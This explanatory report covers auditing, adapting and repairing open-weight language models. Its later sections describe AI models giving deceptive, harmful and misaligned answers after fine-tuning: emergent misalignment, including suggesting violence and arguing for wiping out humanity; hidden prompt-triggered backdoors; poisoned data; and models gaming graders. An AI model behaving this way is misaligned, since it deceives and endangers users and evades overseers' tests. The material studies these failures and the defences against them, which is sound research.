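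The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of machines. Gensyn trained the model on 48 H100 processors in six machines, but an auditor can repeat a step on a single processor, even one in a laptop. The audit program loads the weights, rebuilds the same batches of text and does the 48 processors' work one after another. It adds up their gradients in the original order, updates the weights and compares their checksum with the published one. The results should match exactly, so the audit needs no margin of error that a dishonest developer could exploit.

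Gensyn had to restart the run several times from saved checkpoints. Each restart repeated some earlier steps, and the company used the checksums to confirm that the results matched.

Most steps processed 4.7 million tokens, which would take a single H100 about 15 minutes. Repeating all 80,957 steps would take it more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. A thousand volunteers with an H100 each could finish in less than a day, but ordinary computers would take much longer. If volunteers checked only 60% of the steps, a developer who had cheated in one step would have a 40% chance of going undetected. The scheme needs enough willing auditors, and projects that rely on reproducible builds have struggled to attract them. Donaghy and colleagues do not say how much of the run outsiders have checked.

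### The cost of exact repetition

Fixing the order of operations stops processors from using their fastest methods. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The table gives the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues measured on the six machines, and how long 400 billion tokens would take at each speed.

| Software | Tokens per second | Time for 400 billion tokens |
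|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 4 days |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 36 days |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 21 days |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a checksum at every step | 169,400 | 27 days |

Donaghy and colleagues say that reproducible training takes about five times the resources of ordinary training, the ratio between the first and third rows. The actual run also calculated a checksum at every step, as in the last row, which raises the ratio to nearly seven. Gensyn expects to remove most of the checksum overhead by calculating the checksums on the graphics processors.

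The slower speed also led to a weaker model. OLMo 2 1B, which is about the same size, was pretrained on ten times as much text and averaged 61.5 on ten standard tests, compared with 50.1 for OPEN-1B. The 8-bit calculations probably account for a little of the gap, since OPEN-1B predicted text slightly worse than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

### What the OPEN-1B audit leaves out

The audit covers only pretraining, and Gensyn released only a pretrained model. A company that wanted an assistant would have to post-train it or use someone else's post-trained version, and the published checksums would not cover that work. Post-training would give someone another chance to plant a hidden behaviour.

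The audit depends on RepOps, a proprietary library. If it contained an error or a deliberate alteration, every auditor would reproduce it and still get the matching checksum. An auditor could partly guard against this by running a step with ordinary software and checking that the result is close, but would then have to accept small differences again.

An exact match also proves nothing about the quality of the data. An auditor can be certain which documents went into the model, but not what it learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove biases from a model, but their claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" is too strong. If someone had planted poisoned pages on the public web before Gensyn collected its data, every step would still pass the audit.

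The leading models are also far larger than OPEN-1B; Kimi K3 has about 1,700 times as many weights. Few developers would accept a fivefold increase in training costs. Zingg and colleagues conclude that such verification is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and is too burdensome for verifiers.

If a model had passed every step of the audit and the reference code did not appear in the published data, the purchasing company could rule out undeclared pretraining documents. It would then look for the cause in differently worded text or in the post-training.

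## Adapting an open model to an organisation's needs

The purchasing company can try to remove its assistant's bias without first finding out where the bias came from. Because it has the weights, it can train the assistant further on orders that its own buyers handled well. It could use the same methods to teach the assistant the company's product codes or a language the developer neglected.

The methods differ in what the organisation has to supply and how much of the model they change. (Steering, described earlier, changes only the activations while the model runs.)

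| Method | What goes in | What changes | What it costs | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a fact | One corrected statement | A few weight matrices, slightly | Minutes on a machine that can run the model | One stable fact |
| LoRA | Hundreds to thousands of examples | Small added matrices | One consumer graphics card for a small model | Formats, tone, sorting tasks |
| Full fine-tuning | The same examples, or more | Every weight | Several times the memory needed to run the model | Harder tasks on which LoRA falls short |
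| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score answers | Every weight, or small added matrices | Many trial answers for each task | Work that a program or judge can score |
| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens of text | Every weight | Tens of thousands of processor-hours for a large model | A new field or language |
| Compression | The model, sometimes with sample text | The precision or number of weights | Anything from minutes to a new training run | Smaller or cheaper machines |
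| Merging | Two or more related models | Every weight, by averaging | Almost no computation | Combining skills that separate models already have |

### Editing a single fact

Suppose a supplier has moved its head office from Lyon to Turin, but the model still answers "Lyon". An engineer can try to correct this by changing a weight matrix (a grid of weights) in one of the MLP blocks, which seem to play a large part in recalling facts. The matrix *W* turns an input list *k*, which stands for this supplier's head office, into an output *Wk* that leads to "Lyon". The engineer looks for an output *v* that would lead to "Turin", then changes the matrix so that *k* produces *v*. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

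*W*(new) = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

The term (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ is a grid made by multiplying every number in *v* − *Wk* by every number in *k*. Suppose *W* returns any input unchanged, *k* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 1). The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and leaves the unrelated input (0, 1) unchanged. But it turns (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with *k*, into (0, 1.4). An edit can therefore affect related facts, although the better methods adjust the formula to limit this.

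Editing a model makes little sense for information that changes every week, such as prices. An organisation can store such information in a database and have a program add the relevant entries to the prompt, a technique called retrieval.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on the organisation's own examples and adjusts every weight. The training program also has to store a gradient and some running averages for each weight, so a common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-weight model that needs only 14 GB to run. For models with more than 100 billion weights, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a requirement in the terabytes. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) states that full fine-tuning is also more likely to overfit a small dataset, which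 means learning its quirks instead of the general task. An organisation with several tasks also has to store a full copy of the model for each one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices whose product is added to each large one:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is the original matrix, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The organisation chooses the rank *r*, which is much smaller than *d* or *k*, and the constant *α*, which controls the strength of the change.

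For example, a 3 by 3 matrix of rank 1 can be written as the product of a column *B* and a row *A*. If *B* is (1, 2, 0) and *A* is (0.1, 0, 0.3), the product has the rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of *A*. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. Full fine-tuning would train all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At rank 16, *B* and *A* contain 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) gives the general count as *r*(*d* + *k*), instead of *d* × *k* for full fine-tuning.

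Training normally starts with *B* set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the organisation can add *BA* to the original weights permanently, and *BaLoRA* (2026) points out that the model then takes no more computation to run than the original. The organisation can also keep the small matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and use several adapters with one copy of the model.

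With LoRA, an individual can fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) used LoRA to adapt a model for Wisconsin's transport department because full fine-tuning needs more computing power than most institutions can afford.

LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), but it tends to preserve more of what the model already knew. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). An organisation that gets a poor result should therefore try a few other learning rates before paying for full fine-tuning.

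### Reinforcement learning on the organisation's own tasks

For reinforcement learning, the organisation supplies tasks and a grader instead of sample answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a cycle in which the model writes several answers to each task, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the purchasing assistant answers the same order eight times. The grader gives 1 point for recommending the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, and 0 otherwise. If two answers score 1, the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training weights each answer by how far its score is from the average, so it makes the two good answers more likely with a weight of 0.75 each and the other six less likely with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight answers had the same score, the model would learn nothing from that order, so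 the company needs tasks that the model gets right only some of the time.

Google Cloud tells customers that reinforcement learning typically takes dozens to a few hundred tasks, while supervised fine-tuning takes hundreds to thousands of examples. Writing a good grader may take more work than collecting the tasks, because the model learns to do whatever the grader rewards.

The legal information and news company Thomson Reuters used a grader to teach its Thomson models to cite sources. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues tracked the small version during this training. The share of claims that the cited source fully supported rose from 47% to 65%. The model quickly learned to attach a citation, and the share of claims without one fell from 13% to about 1%. Choosing the right citation was harder, and the share of claims with an irrelevant one fell only from 19% to 14%.

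### Continued pretraining

An organisation can teach a model a whole field through continued pretraining, which resumes training the model to predict the next token, using a large body of text from that field. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is a poor way to do this.

Thomson Reuters began with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and a collection of more than 19 trillion tokens, including contracts, court rulings and decades of news. With the company DatologyAI, it reduced the collection to 200 billion tokens in three roughly equal parts:

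- its own documents;
- text that a model had written from those documents, such as a short lesson, with questions and answers, based on a dense court ruling;
- general text, mathematics and code, to help the model keep its existing abilities.

In trials on small models, replacing a public mixture of general text with a more carefully selected one raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points.

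After continued pretraining came preference training and reinforcement learning. The published running times give these totals for the large model on Nvidia B200 processors:

| Stage | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 |
| Preference training | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the processors that graded answers | 50,500 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that this final run cost less than $450,000, or about $5 per processor-hour. The whole effort, including staff, experiments and reusable software, cost about $40 million. An organisation that budgets only for the final run would badly underestimate the cost, though it could avoid some of the experiments by using the published recipe.

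### Compressing and merging models

Quantising a 7-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces its files from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Two other kinds of compression reduce the number of weights. Pruning removes those that seem to contribute least, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If an organisation has the larger model's weights, the smaller model can learn from the probabilities the larger one gives to every possible next token, instead of just the text it produces.

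*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes how Nvidia researchers combined pruning and distillation to shrink a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion. The smaller Mistral outperformed other models of its size on common tests. But another study found that Llama 3 got significantly worse when compressed to very low precision.

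Merging usually means averaging the weights of models with the same architecture. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.26 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.23. Merging works best when the models are versions of the same original. For Thomson, continued pretraining had damaged the model's ability to handle long documents, and merging followed by further training largely restored it.

In one older example, researchers merged a general model with a biology model and fine-tuned the result, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular medical tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a leading closed model at the time, but newer models have long since overtaken it. Any lead an organisation gains by adapting a model is likely to be temporary.

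### What researchers use the weights for

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how researchers use open-weight models. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight model families and found 258 that needed access to the weights (242 after removing duplicates). Many papers used the weights in more than one way.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
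|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compression | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

They also found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all by prompting rather than fine-tuning. In a separate search, they found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models.

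Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted the models, so the 67% figure is not the share of all research with open-weight models that involves fine-tuning. They searched for model names in titles and abstracts and mostly read the most-cited results, which favours older work and well-known American models. They also chose model families for popularity and performance, so they did not include fully open models such as OLMo.

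The papers date from 2019 to 2024, and business use has changed a lot since then. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel's AI service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The CSET study covers only published research, so it cannot show how many of those users adapt the models.

### Thomson before and after

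Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Qwen model, Thomson and several competitors. Their comparison includes Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest average of the closed models.

| Test | Original Qwen | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 scores | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal work (average of ten scores) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Harvey's test of legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
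| Tax (average of two scores) | 81.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

The average rose by 5.5 points, but gains in political neutrality and long documents account for just over half of that. Without those two scores, the average gain is 2.9 points.

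Much of the improvement on those two tests came before the main training, when Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London changed the model's values. They weakened internal patterns linked to unwanted behaviour, then trained the model to prefer answers that followed a published set of principles, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. This step took only about 210 processor-hours and raised the political neutrality score from 51.5 to 85.3 and the long-document score from 53.0 to 74.6. Such a brief edit is unlikely to have taught the model to read long documents, so the original model's low score probably had a cause other than a lack of that skill, such as the way it responded to the test.

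The gains in legal work, especially the 15-point rise on Harvey's test, are more convincing evidence that the expensive stages were worthwhile. Thomson got somewhat worse in coding, factual accuracy and robustness. The next section covers losses of this kind.

Legal experts also compared answers in more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had written them. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answers to GPT-5.6 Sol's in 57% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 33%. But Thomson had access to Thomson Reuters' legal databases, while its competitors had only the web, so the results compare whole products rather than the models alone. According to SiliconANGLE, Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models in the company's internal tests when all had only the web.

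All these measurements come from the company that built the model. There is little independent evidence, though a law professor quoted in The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* asked it corporate tax questions and preferred its answers, while ChatGPT and Claude had also answered correctly.

Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on average without any adaptation, so quality alone would not justify the project. Thomson Reuters also wanted lower running costs and control over the model. The company still uses closed models for most of its work. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of documents.

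### When better instructions are enough

The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to sort financial documents the way its investors would, for example, deciding whether a news story was worth reading. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested closed models on six such tasks, first with a prompt that only stated the task and then with instructions written by the firm's experts.

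| Model | Accuracy with a simple prompt | Accuracy with expert instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

Some of the improvement came from letting the models label a story "relevant but uninteresting". When they could only label stories as relevant or not, they had trouble with items such as a small company's stock market listing, which is financial news but of little interest to Bridgewater.

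Automatic methods for improving the prompts gave no further gains, and every model stayed below the 80% that the investors wanted. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned an open-weight model on documents that experts had labelled. They report that the fine-tuned model was more accurate than all the closed models and cost much less to run.

Expert instructions added 24 to 32 points, and even a perfect model could have added only about 22 more. An organisation that compared a fine-tuned model with a closed model given a simple prompt would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of fine-tuning. Su and colleagues worked with Thinking Machines, which sells the fine-tuning service they used and so has an interest in a good result.

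Adapting a model's instructions can also reduce costs. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking test and, in one setup, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The reported costs exclude developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

Fine-tuning can improve a model at some tasks but make it worse at others, as Lorica reports happened in Thomson Reuters' early attempts with LoRA. The software company C3 AI, however, had a good reason to train its own model. Its programming system was missing from public training data, and models with retrieval alone passed only 11% of its coding tests. Adding agents and tools to leading models raised this to about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes.

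Adapting a model to make it cheaper to run saves money only if the organisation uses it enough. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on an adaptation that cuts the cost of processing a document from 5 cents to 1 cent. It would have to process 2.5 million documents to break even, and a cheaper closed model might come out before then.

### Fine-tuning sold by closed providers

Some closed providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, chooses a few settings and uses the fine-tuned model through the provider's service. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 MB of data unless a customer requested more. This was half the limit at the start of their study. Customers could see basic measures of progress but could not examine the model's internals or use their own training method.

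OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. They can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the model it is based on. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning listed only o4-mini as supported, and the company scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026.

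Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service, which offers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For reinforcement learning, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the older Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud recommends finding the best prompt first and fine-tuning only if that is not enough.

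The distinction between open and closed models is also less clear than in the CSET study, which treated continued pretraining as possible only with open weights. Reddit has since adapted one of Amazon's closed Nova models through Nova Forge, a service that gives customers access to checkpoints and manages the training infrastructure.

For a narrow task with a few hundred examples, a closed service may be the easiest option, particularly if the organisation has no engineers to run a model. It is a poor choice if the organisation wants to inspect the changes or keep the result for many years.

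### Fixed versions, private data and licences

A customer that fine-tunes a closed model can lose its work when the provider retires the base model. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in its product faced a June 2026 shutdown while Google did not yet offer fine-tuning for any newer generation. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models but may give only two weeks for previews.

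No provider can retire an adapted model that an organisation runs itself. But to switch to a better model, the organisation usually has to repeat the adaptation, because a LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained on. C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of open models. The examples, grader and tests are worth keeping carefully because the organisation can reuse them with later models.

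Training on its own machines also lets an organisation use confidential data without sending them to a supplier. Renting a managed service removes this advantage, because the data then go to the cloud provider, as they would with a closed model. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes one such service, which adapts open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, without the customer managing any hardware.

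With retrieval, a company can limit which employees can search a private document, and it can delete the document later. If the company trains a model on the document instead, any user of the model may be able to extract parts of it, and removing its contents from the model is much harder.

The original model's licence usually still applies to an adapted version. A large company that fine-tuned Kimi K3 and sold access to the result as a cloud service would probably need an agreement with Moonshot. The company that adapts a model may also add its own restrictions, as Thomson Reuters did when it released the small version of Thomson for academic and non-commercial use only. A law firm could download that version to study it, but would need different terms to use it for paying clients.

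## Side effects of modification and the difficulty of repair

An organisation that fine-tunes a model chooses the training examples but does not control everything the model learns from them. Thomson Reuters made a model better at legal work but also somewhat worse at coding. The same weights serve every task, and the training program measures errors only on the organisation's own examples. It therefore does not penalise an adjustment that improves answers to purchasing questions but also makes the model more willing to help with fraud.

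### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gave early evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the effect of this training. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

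| Training data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so the problem is not peculiar to open weights.

Fine-tuning can also make newer models less safe, though it does not always do so. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six safety measures. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made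 one model, UltraMedical, safer and three others less safe. A company cannot tell from the subject of its training data whether fine-tuning will make its own model safer or less safe.

An organisation can also miss safety damage from fine-tuning if it tests only in English. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier, Qwen3Guard, to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English. Removing the Korean examples from the fine-tuning data made no clear difference. In Swahili, which was not in the fine-tuning data, the share of harmful prompts the model refused fell by 9.3 percentage points.

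The classifier exaggerated the rise in Korean. After the fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that it flagged also rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because the model's style had changed. If the same error affected the harmful prompts, the true rise there would be 7.2 points instead of 12.7. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them, and all three found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

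### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

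According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for teaching purposes.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice on various subjects, and even with examples that look harmless one by one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions and tasks. They left out any test item on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated:

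shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 50% of tests before the training and 75% afterwards, the shift would be 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model always shows the behaviour after the training.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
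| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Some of Ministral's high score may come from its loss of ability, since a less capable model also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this may be mainly because the researchers' LoRA setup did not alter the unusual component that most of its layers use in place of ordinary attention. Each figure also comes from a single training run per dataset.

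For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift. A company with sound training examples has much less reason to worry about emergent misalignment, but it has to know that its examples are sound. If its buyers secretly took payments to favour a supplier, an assistant trained on their past orders might learn broader misaligned behaviour as well as a preference for that supplier.

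Some researchers question how robust the phenomenon is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for answer length, they also found that most of the apparent quick recovery reported in earlier work, after a little training on good examples, disappeared.

### Why a narrow change spreads

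Refusals may weaken because they depend on a small part of what the weights encode, which training for another task can easily overwrite. Nikkumbh and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Random changes to the weights, as large as those from fine-tuning, produced no detectable rise in flagged Korean answers, so the size of the change alone does not explain the rise after fine-tuning. General damage to the model does not fully explain it either, because when they trained the model to summarise news, its summaries improved but the flagged share in Korean still rose by 4.5 points.

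*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If the two kinds of change overlap, a company cannot protect either safety or ability without limiting the other.

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment involves personas. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. An assistant that adds security flaws to code without warning the user resembles a malicious character, so training on such code may make the model act more like that character outside coding too. The teaching example fits this explanation, because a well-meaning assistant could also write insecure code for a class.

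*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea by looking for directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. The directions were already present before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. As in other steering experiments, the result from removal is stronger evidence than the result from addition.

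Other studies suggest that the tendency is partly present before fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention components most closely associated with misalignment in separately trained models, and three of the top five were in the same places in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

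Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

### Countermeasures that hide the problem

Mixing good examples into the training data, or training on them afterwards, is not a reliable precaution. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that both methods can produce a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, so the training had in effect created an unintended backdoor.

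The table shows the rates of misaligned answers in three other experiments.

| Training | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

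In the first two rows, the only resemblance was a system prompt that asked for the answer as Python text. Training on good conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing, but did not completely remove the problem. The researchers saw the same pattern in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that describes or requests bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model tends to associate the behaviour with that prompt instead of adopting it everywhere, and the developer leaves the prompt out in deployment.

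The association can be looser than the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt. Afterwards, the harmless system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought out misaligned answers, which it had not done with the original model. In another test, they trained the model on deliberately wrong trivia answers with a different inoculation prompt. When they restored that prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

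Several newer methods help, but the evidence for them is thinner:

- **Earlier inoculation:** *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to mid-training. After later training on risky advice, misalignment on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41% without it. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on those subjects and better on the risky advice itself.
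- **Self-reports:** *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed a model's reports about itself into the training data. This generally worked better than adding ordinary good examples. Combined with inoculation prompting, it also reduced misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt.
- **Blocking the persona:** removing the persona directions during training eliminated misalignment in the experiment described above, but it requires access to the activations and a way to find the directions.

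### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested two ways to preserve refusals, using 47 of the original model's own refusals as examples. One method, SafeGrad, compares the gradient of the company's task, *g*, with the gradient of the refusal examples, *s*. If *g* · *s* is negative, a training step that helps the task would make refusals less likely, so the method removes the conflicting part:

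*g*′ = *g* − ((*g* · *s*) / (*s* · *s*))*s*

If *g* is (3, −2) and *s* is (0, 1), then *g* · *s* is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns from the first number but no longer moves against the refusals. SafeGrad reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers from 12.7 points to 4.4.

The simpler method was to add five copies of the 47 refusals to the training data. This reduced the rise even more, but the model refused harmless requests more often. A company could try this method without special software, since it only has to collect refusals from the model it already has.

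### Comparing a model before and after

An organisation that has kept the original weights can run the old and new models on the same prompts with the same software. Its tests should cover more than the task it trained for:

- harmful requests, in every language its users write in;
- harmless requests that sound alarming, to detect excessive refusals;
- general skills such as reasoning and following instructions;
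- unrelated questions written in the format of the training examples, to detect conditional misalignment.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need separate scores, because with a single score a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. SafeTune, a software library that Seth and colleagues built to measure and repair this kind of damage, averages refusals over seven tests of harmful requests and reports unnecessary refusals separately.

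Using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more precise, because only the answers that changed matter. In one of Nikkumbh and colleagues' training runs, the classifier changed its verdict on 53 of the 291 Korean prompts. Since the overall rise was 14.1 points, 47 answers must have got worse and 6 better. If fine-tuning had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 million trials. People should still read some of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, since a classifier can react to a change in style.

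A short list of questions is not enough to detect misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Many researchers use eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions on average, but showed an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. After training on one set of flawed mathematics data, the shift in deception was 0.31, again with no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

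After trying to train the bias away, the company with the purchasing assistant should therefore repeat its thousand purchasing questions, add orders with the suspicious reference code, and then run the wider tests. If the bias has gone from ordinary orders but remains in orders with the code, the training has hidden the fault instead of repairing it.

### Why a model is harder to repair than software

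Programmers can usually fix a security flaw in software by changing a few lines of code, and an automatic update then delivers the fix to users. Zingg and colleagues argue that neither step works well for language models.

A company can easily undo its own change to a model by deleting a LoRA adapter or going back to the original file. This does not help if the original model already had a fault. No single line of code causes such a fault, so the company would have to train or edit the weights and hope that the correction applies to every situation where it appears.

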